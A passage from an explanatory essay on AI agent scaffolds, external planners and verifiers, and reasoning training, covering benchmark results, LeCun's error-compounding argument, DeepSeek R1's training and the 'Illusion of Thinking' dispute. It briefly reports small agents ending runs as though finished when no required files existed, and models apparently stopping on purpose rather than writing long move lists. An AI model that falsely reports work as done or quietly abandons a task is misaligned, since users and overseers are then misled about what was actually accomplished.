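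These findings weaken part of the evidence from Hu and colleagues. Liu and Han calculate that even a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points only 80% of the time. A lead of 2.7 points on 300 tasks is only eight tasks, so the steady narrowing among the Qwen models could easily be noise. The component results are more reliable, because the main gains and losses were in the same direction in both models.

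But chance can't explain every large gap. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) averaged three runs for each pairing and still found a 24.3-point difference between scaffolds using the same Qwen model. Some of that difference may reflect how well each scaffold was connected to the test. Liu and Han cite a comparison on the same benchmark in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one.

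### Weak models and strong models

If scaffolds only made up for models' weaknesses, stronger models should gain less from them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered this prediction before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, a scaffold that writes a full plan before acting, and a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

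On the easier questions, the prediction held for the three Claude models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap, at 28 points, compared with 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet. Opus answered 56 percent correctly in the ReAct loop and 84 percent with planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a software fault at the provider. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points. The ReAct loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

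CORE-Bench shows a similar pattern. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 solved 26.7 percent of the hardest tasks in CORE-Agent and 11.1 percent in a general scaffold. The weaker GPT-OSS-120B solved 11.1 percent in CORE-Agent and 8.9 percent in the general scaffold, a difference of one task. In later runs, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42 percent in CORE-Agent and 78 percent in Claude Code. CORE-Agent, which had helped the earlier models, was now 36 points behind another scaffold, a larger gap than either earlier model had shown.

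Hu and colleagues describe elaborate scaffolds as compensating for weak models on bug repair and amplifying strong ones on open-ended work. A little arithmetic shows how one scaffold can do both. Let *b* be the share of tasks that a model solves without some addition. Let *u* be the chance that the addition rescues a task the model would have failed, and *h* the chance that it spoils one the model would have solved. Then

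gain = *u*(1 − *b*) − *hb*.

Better models usually have a higher *b*, so the scaffold has fewer failures to fix. But they also use help better, which raises *u*. Suppose *h* is zero and *u* is 5 percent for a weak model, 30 percent for a middling one and 50 percent for a strong one. If the three models already solve 20, 50 and 90 percent of a set of routine tasks, they gain 4, 15 and 5 points. If they solve 0, 10 and 40 percent of a harder set, they gain 5, 27 and 30 points. The gains on routine tasks resemble the DeepSeek results on bug repair, and the gains on harder tasks resemble those on ProgramBench.

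The value of *u* depends on how much skill a model needs to use the help. Some additions, such as a simple rule that blocks repeated actions, require almost none. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five scaffolds on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, which are tiny by current standards. In 127 of 357 runs, the agent left none of the required files, yet 85 of those runs ended normally, as though it had done the work. The rule against repeated actions, which strong models rarely need, raised the smallest model's score by 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

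A scaffold can contain most of the solution. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes scaffolds that a stronger AI system built automatically for GPT-5.4-mini. With them, the small model beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks. It did best on a test about people's beliefs, where the scaffold could apply an explicit shortcut every time.

Other additions rely on the model's own judgement. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews each step and can replace it. This did better than an automatically optimized scaffold made of ordinary code by 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but did 12 points worse for the weakest model, a small Qwen. The Qwen reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps it looked at, often with worse ones. In the formula, *h* was high because the reviewer was no better than the agent it was reviewing.

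### Can training make the scaffold unnecessary?

A network can't open a file by itself, however much it is trained. Something has to run the commands, store the notes and enforce the permissions, so some scaffold will remain. The dispute is about the plans, reminders, roles and checks that the scaffold also provides to guide the model's work.

There is good evidence that strong models need less of this guidance for programming. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, or used a year-old version, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that predefined tools help models that are poor at using a command line, while models that are good at it do better and cost less with the command line alone. Liu and Han also cite a test of 35 successive releases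 of one scaffold with the same model, in which the score did not improve significantly and token use nearly doubled.

Reasoning training may partly explain why studies disagree about how much scaffolds add. Hu and colleagues and Starace both ran their models with reasoning switched off and found sizeable scaffold effects. Liu and Han generally left it on and found small ones. When they switched it off for one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. This fits the idea that a chain of thought and an elaborate scaffold provide some of the same benefits. But the 11-point drop amounts to only five of 45 tasks, and the studies differ in many other ways.

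Training can also make a model depend on the scaffold it was trained in. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained in one scaffold improved by 13.5 points there but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others. Training in all three raised its scores by 16.0, 9.5 and 20.3 points respectively. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) therefore trains across many small scaffolds, so that the model learns to solve the task and not just to operate one scaffold. *Harness-S* (2026) uses variant scaffolds to help the model solve tasks it had failed, then trains it to succeed without them. The gains lasted in the original scaffold and carried over to Claude Code, although the trained model still scored lower there.

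In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested whether a model could learn to do everything its scaffold does. They trained small networks to complete nested brackets and solve box-pushing puzzles, then added search programs that could back out of mistakes or explore several moves. They also trained new networks of the same size on records of these searches. The new networks never matched the original networks with their scaffolds, whatever the amount or format of the training data. Larger networks did catch up on these tasks. In a separate arithmetic task, a longer chain of thought also closed the gap.

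They also proved a limit on what a network of fixed depth can do without a scaffold. Given a map of one-way streets, such a network cannot determine, for every possible map, whether any route connects two junctions, provided that a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true (that the class NL is not contained in TC⁰). A chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the size of the map does not help, though the proof does not rule out success with much longer chains, such as those that reasoning models write. A scaffold can solve the problem using a model that can only tell whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. It keeps a list of the junctions reached so far and asks the model about the exits from each.

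The same gap appeared with a real language model. Qwen3-1.7B solved 43.6 percent of competition mathematics problems in a scaffold that called it 85 times and combined the answers. After training on records of those runs, it solved about 36 percent in a single attempt, and a model with 4 billion weights closed the gap. A developer who trains a larger model can therefore sometimes stop using a scaffold, but the larger model may also gain from one, as Opus did on the harder GAIA questions.

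## Can planning and search be supplied from outside the model?

Besides keeping a task list, some scaffolds check each step a model proposes, compare many candidate plans, or hand the problem to a conventional planning program. Whether these methods help depends partly on why language models fail at long tasks. The best-known explanation is a short calculation by LeCun.

### The compounding-error argument

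In his 2024 lecture slides, LeCun supposes that each token a model writes has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the answer never gets back. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

The same formula applies to the steps of a plan. If *e* is 0.01, a 100-step plan succeeds 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-step plan almost never does. LeCun called such models "doomed" and thought only a major redesign could fix the problem. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that he was still calling them doomed in September 2025.

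Now add a verifier that inspects every step, catches a share *c* of the errors and makes the model try again. An attempt is correct with probability 1 − *e*, wrong and caught with probability *ec*, and wrong but missed with probability *e*(1 − *c*). Caught attempts don't count, so the error left in each step is

*e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ec*).

With *c* = 0.9, this is about 0.001, and the 100-step plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The model itself has not improved, and each run needs only about one retry.

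The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the verifier never rejects a correct step, and that the model can undo a step. The last assumption holds for writing a line of algebra but not for sending an email. If the verifier also rejected half of all correct steps, the model would need about twice as many attempts, but the plan would still succeed about 82 percent of the time.

The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total, a task that needs no planning. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models that answered directly made more mistakes on later turns, and larger models were no more resistant. For these models, errors compound faster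 than LeCun's formula predicts. Models that wrote a chain of thought were not affected. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn without a chain of thought, while GPT-5, with reasoning, completed over 2,100.

LeCun's formula seems too pessimistic for longer and more varied work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task, which is the same formula with minutes in place of tokens. He withdrew the proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that every model's failure rate falls as a task continues. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate would suggest, although people's failure rates fall even more steeply.

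Where errors are close to independent, even a verifier may be unnecessary. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. Their scaffold made separate model calls for every move, giving each call only the current position, the previous move and the strategy. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead. If a model is right with probability *p* and its wrong answers all agree, a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability

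*p*^*k*/(*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the remaining error is about one in a million. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, a sign that errors were not fully independent.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that language models can't complete very long tasks. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the result shows only that models can carry out a plan they are given.

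### Plans from the model, checks from outside

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks language models can't make plans reliably on their own but are good at suggesting them. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues describe the models as large, unreliable memories. They argue that a model can't be reasoning in any principled way, partly because it spends the same time on every token, however hard the question.

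GPT-4 also failed to check its own work reliably in an experiment where it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Asking it to criticize and revise its answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognize correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

The *LLM-Modulo framework* leaves the checking to other software:

1. The model proposes a plan.
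2. A set of critics examines it. Some check whether the plan works, and these have to be reliable programs. Others judge matters such as style, and these can be language models.
3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. When every correctness critic approves, the system returns the plan.

A plan from this loop is correct as long as the critics' description of the problem is correct. But the loop finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a good one.

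Much of the evidence came from *PlanBench* (2022), the test set that contains the block-stacking puzzles and their disguised versions. GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain puzzles and at most 4 percent of the disguised ones. When VAL, a program that checks plans, gave it feedback, it solved 82 percent of the plain puzzles within 15 rounds but only about 10 percent of the disguised ones. VAL works equally well on both, so the difference comes from the plans the model proposes. Even on the plain puzzles, if each try had an independent one-in-three chance of success, 15 tries should produce a solution more than 99 percent of the time. The model was evidently getting some puzzles wrong repeatedly, despite feedback on its errors.

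Reasoning models soon did much better without a critic. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the plain puzzles, 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, and 37.3 percent of those in which random strings replaced the names. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, the conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 disguised puzzles, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

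### How newer models plan

PlanBench's block puzzles are small, with at most five blocks and 16 moves in the best solution. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 new and much harder tasks of eight kinds, modelled on a planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

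| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

These results make "language models cannot plan" untenable as a general claim. Corrêa and colleagues think reasoning training probably explains GPT-5's improvement over earlier models. Each token takes the same time, but Gemini's chains of thought were much longer on tasks with random names, so the model does use more computation on harder problems.

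Gemini recognized four of the eight kinds of task despite the random names, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped with those. But on the four it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than in the ordinary versions. Conventional planners still did clearly better on some kinds of task, such as planning routes for planetary rovers, and used far less computing power. The study accepted any valid plan, which is an easier test than requiring the shortest one.

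An external planner still helps some models a great deal. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates the problem into PDDL, a formal language for stating which actions are possible and what each one changes, and a conventional planner then solves it. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 7 and 49 percent alone and between 90 and 100 percent with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent with or without the planner.

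GPT-5.4's low unaided scores may reflect its settings more than its ability, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent unaided on the same tasks. The planner also did not help GPT-5.4 plan trips. The model solved 5 percent of those tasks alone and 3 percent with the full system.

The difficulty can also lie in translating the problem for the planner. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on a box-pushing puzzle reduced to a straight corridor. The player only has to push one box to the far end, but the models' answers became unreliable beyond about 25 moves. Giving them a planner helped only modestly. Any planner can solve a corridor, so the remaining failures probably came from the descriptions the models gave it. Monti and colleagues suspect that the models miscounted the corridor's length, in which case the planner's solution would not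 fit the real puzzle.

### Searching among proposals

A scaffold can also search without a conventional planner, by asking the model for several possible next steps and exploring the better ones. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, the model proposes partial solutions and rates how promising each is. An ordinary program keeps the best, extends them and abandons dead ends. Using this method, GPT-4 solved 74 percent of a set of puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, compared with 4 percent using an ordinary chain of thought.

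Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the tree is mainly a way to produce varied prompts, which people design for each kind of problem. Checking whether a sum equals 24 is also trivial for a program, and they found that the model's own criticisms on this puzzle were often wrong. Still, the jump from 4 to 74 percent shows that the model could produce the right steps far more often than a single attempt revealed. In that respect, the search brought out an ability the model already had.

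RAP, a related method, comes closer to what LeCun asks for. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes it as treating a language model's reasoning as planning with a world model. The language model itself predicts the result of each action, so the quality of those predictions limits the quality of the search.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over whole programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that runs any program and returns a score. The scaffold prompts language models to change some of the best programs so far, the evaluator scores the results, and good programs join the pool for the next round. After many rounds, this process found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires.

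Random edits to a program usually break it, but a model trained on a great deal of code can produce edits that run and sometimes help. The evaluator lets the search keep the rare improvement and build on it, even if the model can't identify which of its edits was good. A score guides the search better than a pass or fail result because it shows when a program is slightly better than the last one, even if it is still far from the goal.

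### A planning agent with the model taken out

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, measured what the language model still does when a scaffold supplies most of the planning. They used a version of the game Battleship in which the player has 40 shots to find 14 ship squares on an 8 by 8 grid, and can ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are. About a tenth of the information the player receives is wrong.

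The agent is built in layers. The first tracks the agent's beliefs as 500 possible ship layouts, updates them after each observation, and fires at the most likely square. The next looks ahead by estimating how much each shot or question would narrow the possibilities. Another detects when the agent's predictions have been poor for several turns and adjusts its strategy by fixed rules. Only the last layer calls a language model, a small one running locally, to propose the adjustment in place of the fixed rules. Each version played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards.

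| Player | Turns using a language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking only | 0% | 50.0% |
| + look-ahead | 0% | 74.1% |
| + adjustment by fixed rules | 0% | 55.6% |
| + adjustment by a language model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, no scaffold | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, no scaffold | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scaffold | 100% | 77.8% |

Look-ahead added 13 wins and used no model calls. The confidence intervals for the first two versions overlap slightly, although Jung and Son write that they don't, but a difference this large is still unlikely to be chance. The fall from 74 to 56 percent is harder to interpret because the version with fixed rules also asked fewer questions. The best way to judge the model's own contribution is to compare it with that version, and the two differ by one game.

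So this agent kept almost all of its success when the model had almost nothing to do. That is good evidence that planning can come from outside a language model, but weak evidence that a scaffold can give a language model the ability to plan, since the planner mostly replaced the model. That worked in Battleship because the game has a small set of actions and known rules, so programmers could write the look-ahead directly.

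GPT-5-mini without a scaffold won slightly more games than the best layered version. The experiment did not combine GPT-5-mini with the layers, so it can't show whether a stronger model would have gained from the look-ahead. It also didn't test how useful the language model is in forming beliefs. In an earlier Battleship system that Jung and Son cite, the language model wrote its questions as short programs. That system aimed more accurately than any of Jung and Son's versions, though on a different set of boards.

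### When there is no cheap verifier

All these methods need a test that tells good steps or plans from bad ones, and the test has to be quick enough to repeat many times. If one proposal in a thousand is good and each test takes a second, a search will usually find a good one within an hour. If each test is a week-long laboratory experiment, the same search takes about 19 years. For an essay, a business strategy or a choice of research topic, there may be no agreed test.

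Even in mathematics, software can check only part of the work. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) ran an algebra program alongside three language models as the models solved problems. The program tested each equation as it appeared and prompted the model to redo the step if the equation was false. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The checker can't detect a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. In the earlier formula, *c* was well below 0.9. Catching an error also didn't guarantee that the model would fix it, since accuracy rose by only 6 to 10 points among the answers in which the checker found one.

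Formal proof has a similar gap. A proof checker can confirm that every step follows, but *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that when a model has written the statement to be proved, the checker can't verify that the statement is the right one or covers every case. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that correcting errors as they occur slows their build-up, but argues that this fails when quality depends on the finished whole and so can't be checked along the way. For example, the opening chapters of a detective novel may look fine until the ending contradicts the clues.

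One reply is that models can help to build the verifiers. For a travel-planning test, Kambhampati and colleagues had language models list the checks a good itinerary should pass and write code for several of them. With automated critics checking its plans, GPT-3.5 did about six times as well as before, although the best earlier methods had succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time. This approach makes verifiers easier to build when people can say what they want, such as a trip within a budget, but it helps less when it is hard to say what a good result would be.

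Another reply is to use a second model as the judge, or to train models on checkable tasks and hope their judgement improves elsewhere. METR's November 2026 tests give some reason for doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly at work that programs can check, but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

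## Does reasoning training turn quick pattern-matching into deliberate thought?

Reasoning training is meant to have the language model do the slow, careful part of problem-solving in the text it writes before it answers, instead of leaving it to a separate planner or search program. Skeptics and supporters usually judge the result by a standard from psychology.

### System 1 and System 2

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The question comes from the psychologist Shane Frederick's cognitive reflection test. He explained the results with a model that he and Daniel Kahneman had developed. As *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* summarizes it, System 1 answers first, and System 2 may then check the answer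 and reason further if it detects an error.

Bengio borrowed the terms for deep learning, but he wanted System 2 to do more than work slowly. The abstract of his 2019 lecture also lists capturing causality and systematic generalization, and according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021), he aimed in a later talk at handling situations unlike the training data. The criticism that language models have only a System 1 therefore combines several claims: that models do too little computation before answering, can't overrule a tempting first answer, fail on unfamiliar problems, and have no control over their own thinking. Improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve the others.

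Psychologists have a similar doubt about people. *Dual Process Theory* lists about twenty features that researchers have assigned to each kind of thinking, such as fast, unconscious and automatic for System 1. Six pairs of opposite features allow 64 combinations, but a strict two-system theory predicts that people show only two. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* also reports the complaint that the two names merely redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. More careful versions drop most of the list. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes one in which the second kind of thinking is defined by its need for working memory, and some logical judgements are fast and intuitive. That version suits language models best, since a chain of thought gives a model somewhere to keep intermediate results.

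### What written steps add in theory

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. The work within a layer happens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another in one pass, however long the question is. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token is fed back in as input, so the next pass can start from a result that the previous one finished.

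Suppose someone swaps five numbered cups hundreds of times and asks a model for their final order. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers. With a chain of thought, it can write down the order after each swap, so each step requires only the latest order and the next swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the length of the chain of thought affects what a transformer can compute.

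| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most a fairly small class of problems called TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more; they found no concrete problem where it helps |
| About *n* | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets |
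| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

A long enough chain can therefore solve the street-map problem, though Gai, Block and Risteski proved that very short chains can't. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues with an earlier result of this kind, for a modular arithmetic problem that transformers probably can't solve without a chain. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a version for networks that store numbers at a fixed precision. If the network's internal vectors grow slowly with input length, *T* written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can.

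Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume an idealized form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens) and a slightly altered way of rescaling numbers between layers. The negative results depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. The negative results also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a deep network may still handle twenty swaps in one pass. Most importantly, the positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

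Still, they strengthen the reply to Kambhampati and colleagues' objection about the fixed time per token, because they show that writing more tokens lets a model solve a wider range of problems.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Prompting alone can produce a chain of thought, but a model that has only imitated human text has had little practice producing chains that lead to correct answers. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 OpenAI got its first convincing results from training models to form their own chains. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Its first version, R1-Zero, started from a base model and used only reinforcement learning, with no human-written chains to imitate.

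Suppose the training question is what a customer pays for an $80 coat after a 25 percent discount and then 10 percent tax. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's *advantage*, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
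4. The training program adjusts the weights so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely.

With a group of four, the results might look like this. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43.

| Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off the discount, then adds tax to $60 | $66 | 1 | +1.73 |
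| Subtracts 10 from 25 and takes off 15 percent | $68 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Forgets the tax | $60 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Subtracts 10 from 25 and takes off 15 percent | $68 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training strongly reinforces the only correct chain. If three of the four had been correct, each of them would have received +0.58 and the incorrect one −1.73. If all four had been wrong, none would have beaten the average and the model would have learned nothing from the question, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether such training can create new abilities. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning in the required format. When every answer in a group follows the format, that reward raises each score and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels out. Two other terms in the calculation limit how much a single update changes the model and keep the model close to a reference copy, which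 DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

This procedure doesn't specify how the model should reason, and a chain that reaches $66 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that R1-Zero still began to reconsider its own steps and try alternative approaches. Its chains were also hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate selected examples, including about 800,000 in one round, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1.

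### o3 and Chollet's change of mind

In ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples per task and 87.5 percent with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

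Chollet had described language models as stores of small programs, where the model applies whichever program best fits the prompt. On this account, storing more programs doesn't help with a task that needs a new one. He now wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm" because it could combine what it knew into a new program, in the form of a chain of thought, while working on the task. He called it a genuine breakthrough and thought intuitions about AI would need updating.

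There were good reasons to be cautious about the size of the breakthrough. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75 percent of the test's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The higher score cost about $4,560 per task, while people did the tasks for about $5. But the extra samples used to reach that score added only 12 points, and o3 had already made most of the jump from GPT-4o with six samples.

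Chollet still saw two differences from the kind of system he had hoped for. A chain of thought is in ordinary language, so a computer can't run it to test it, and another model has to judge it instead. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. A month later, R1-Zero weakened the second objection considerably by showing that a model can learn to reason this way from checked answers alone, though it doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained o3.

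### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Six months after o3, researchers at Apple published the best-known case against reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested them on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- In *Tower of Hanoi*, a larger disk may never go on top of a smaller one, and *n* disks take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
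- *Checkers Jumping* asks the player to swap two rows of *n* pieces by slides and jumps, in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing* involves pairs of actors and agents who share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- *Blocks World* is a block-stacking puzzle like the plain ones in PlanBench.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but on the largest, every model's score fell to about zero. As the reasoning models approached this collapse, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping barely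 helped.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions could exceed the models' output limits, and that some models stopped on purpose to avoid writing a long list of moves. When asked for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen admits that this test had few trials.

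Output limits don't explain the collapse at eight disks. By Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 255 moves need about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing cases and all Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. They point out that with eight disks the first mistake came around move 40, and that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

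They also defend the ban on programs. A teacher who sets an integral wants to see whether the student understands integration, even though software could solve it at once. This is a fair reason to test models without tools, but listing 255 moves mostly tests care and patience. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, welcomed the Apple results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks and added that people invented computers for such work. The models that wrote a program for Lawsen also left the moves to a computer, but programs for this puzzle are so common that the models may have recalled one.

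Later retests separated some of these explanations. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the output limit. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles it did far better than the original results suggested, and it reliably took 100 pairs across when the boat held four. Length was not the main obstacle in this puzzle, since the hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

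In *LEAD*, a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models the solution strategy and asked for one move per call, much as Meyerson and colleagues had done for their million-move Hanoi run. On Hanoi, errors were rare and evenly spread. In Checkers Jumping, they clustered on a few moves, where OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. A vote among repeated answers can't correct an error that most of them share, and o4-mini failed every puzzle with 13 pieces a side. When Pushkin and Abbé had it write out eight moves ahead wherever its first answers disagreed, then took a vote on the results, it solved 76 percent. Looking ahead sometimes exposed a mistake that couldn't be seen from the single move.

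The hard moves also differed from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the moves themselves. This fits badly with both the view that the models lack a general faculty of reasoning and the view that they have mastered the rule, since a person who understood the strategy wouldn't reliably fail at move 83 and succeed at moves 82 and 84.

Newer models' performance collapses at higher levels of difficulty than that of older models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 could solve the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty. On a water-jug puzzle, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level, and no model passed the fifth.

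### Second thoughts and knowing when to stop

Reasoning models are better at rejecting a tempting first answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have different answers. The reasoning model o3 solved 89, including 41 of the 44 that GPT-4o solved. But o3 still missed 60, and the two models differ in more than reasoning, which may explain some of the gap.

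The improvement is also uneven. *BrainBench* (2026) collects questions in which the obvious reading leads to the wrong answer. On questions where people wrongly assume a default, Claude Opus with thinking scored 87 percent and GPT-4o Mini scored 7 percent. But on questions that depend on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with thinking scored lowest of all the models, at 47 percent, and the small, much older GPT-4o Mini scored highest, at 73 percent. These scores seem to come from few trials, so the reversal may be partly due to chance.

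Models have improved less at controlling their own thinking. In the Apple experiments, they often found the right answer to an easy puzzle early, then kept exploring wrong ones. On hard puzzles, they tended to settle on an early mistake and use the rest of their tokens pursuing it. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini try to solve the Tower of Hanoi together, most trials ended with the pair making legal moves back and forth indefinitely, without recognizing that they were making no progress.

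The shorter reasoning chains on the hardest puzzles are more ambiguous evidence, because a person facing a puzzle that takes a thousand moves might sensibly give up too. But a good reasoner who gives up will usually say so or offer a general method, and these models often returned a wrong list of moves.

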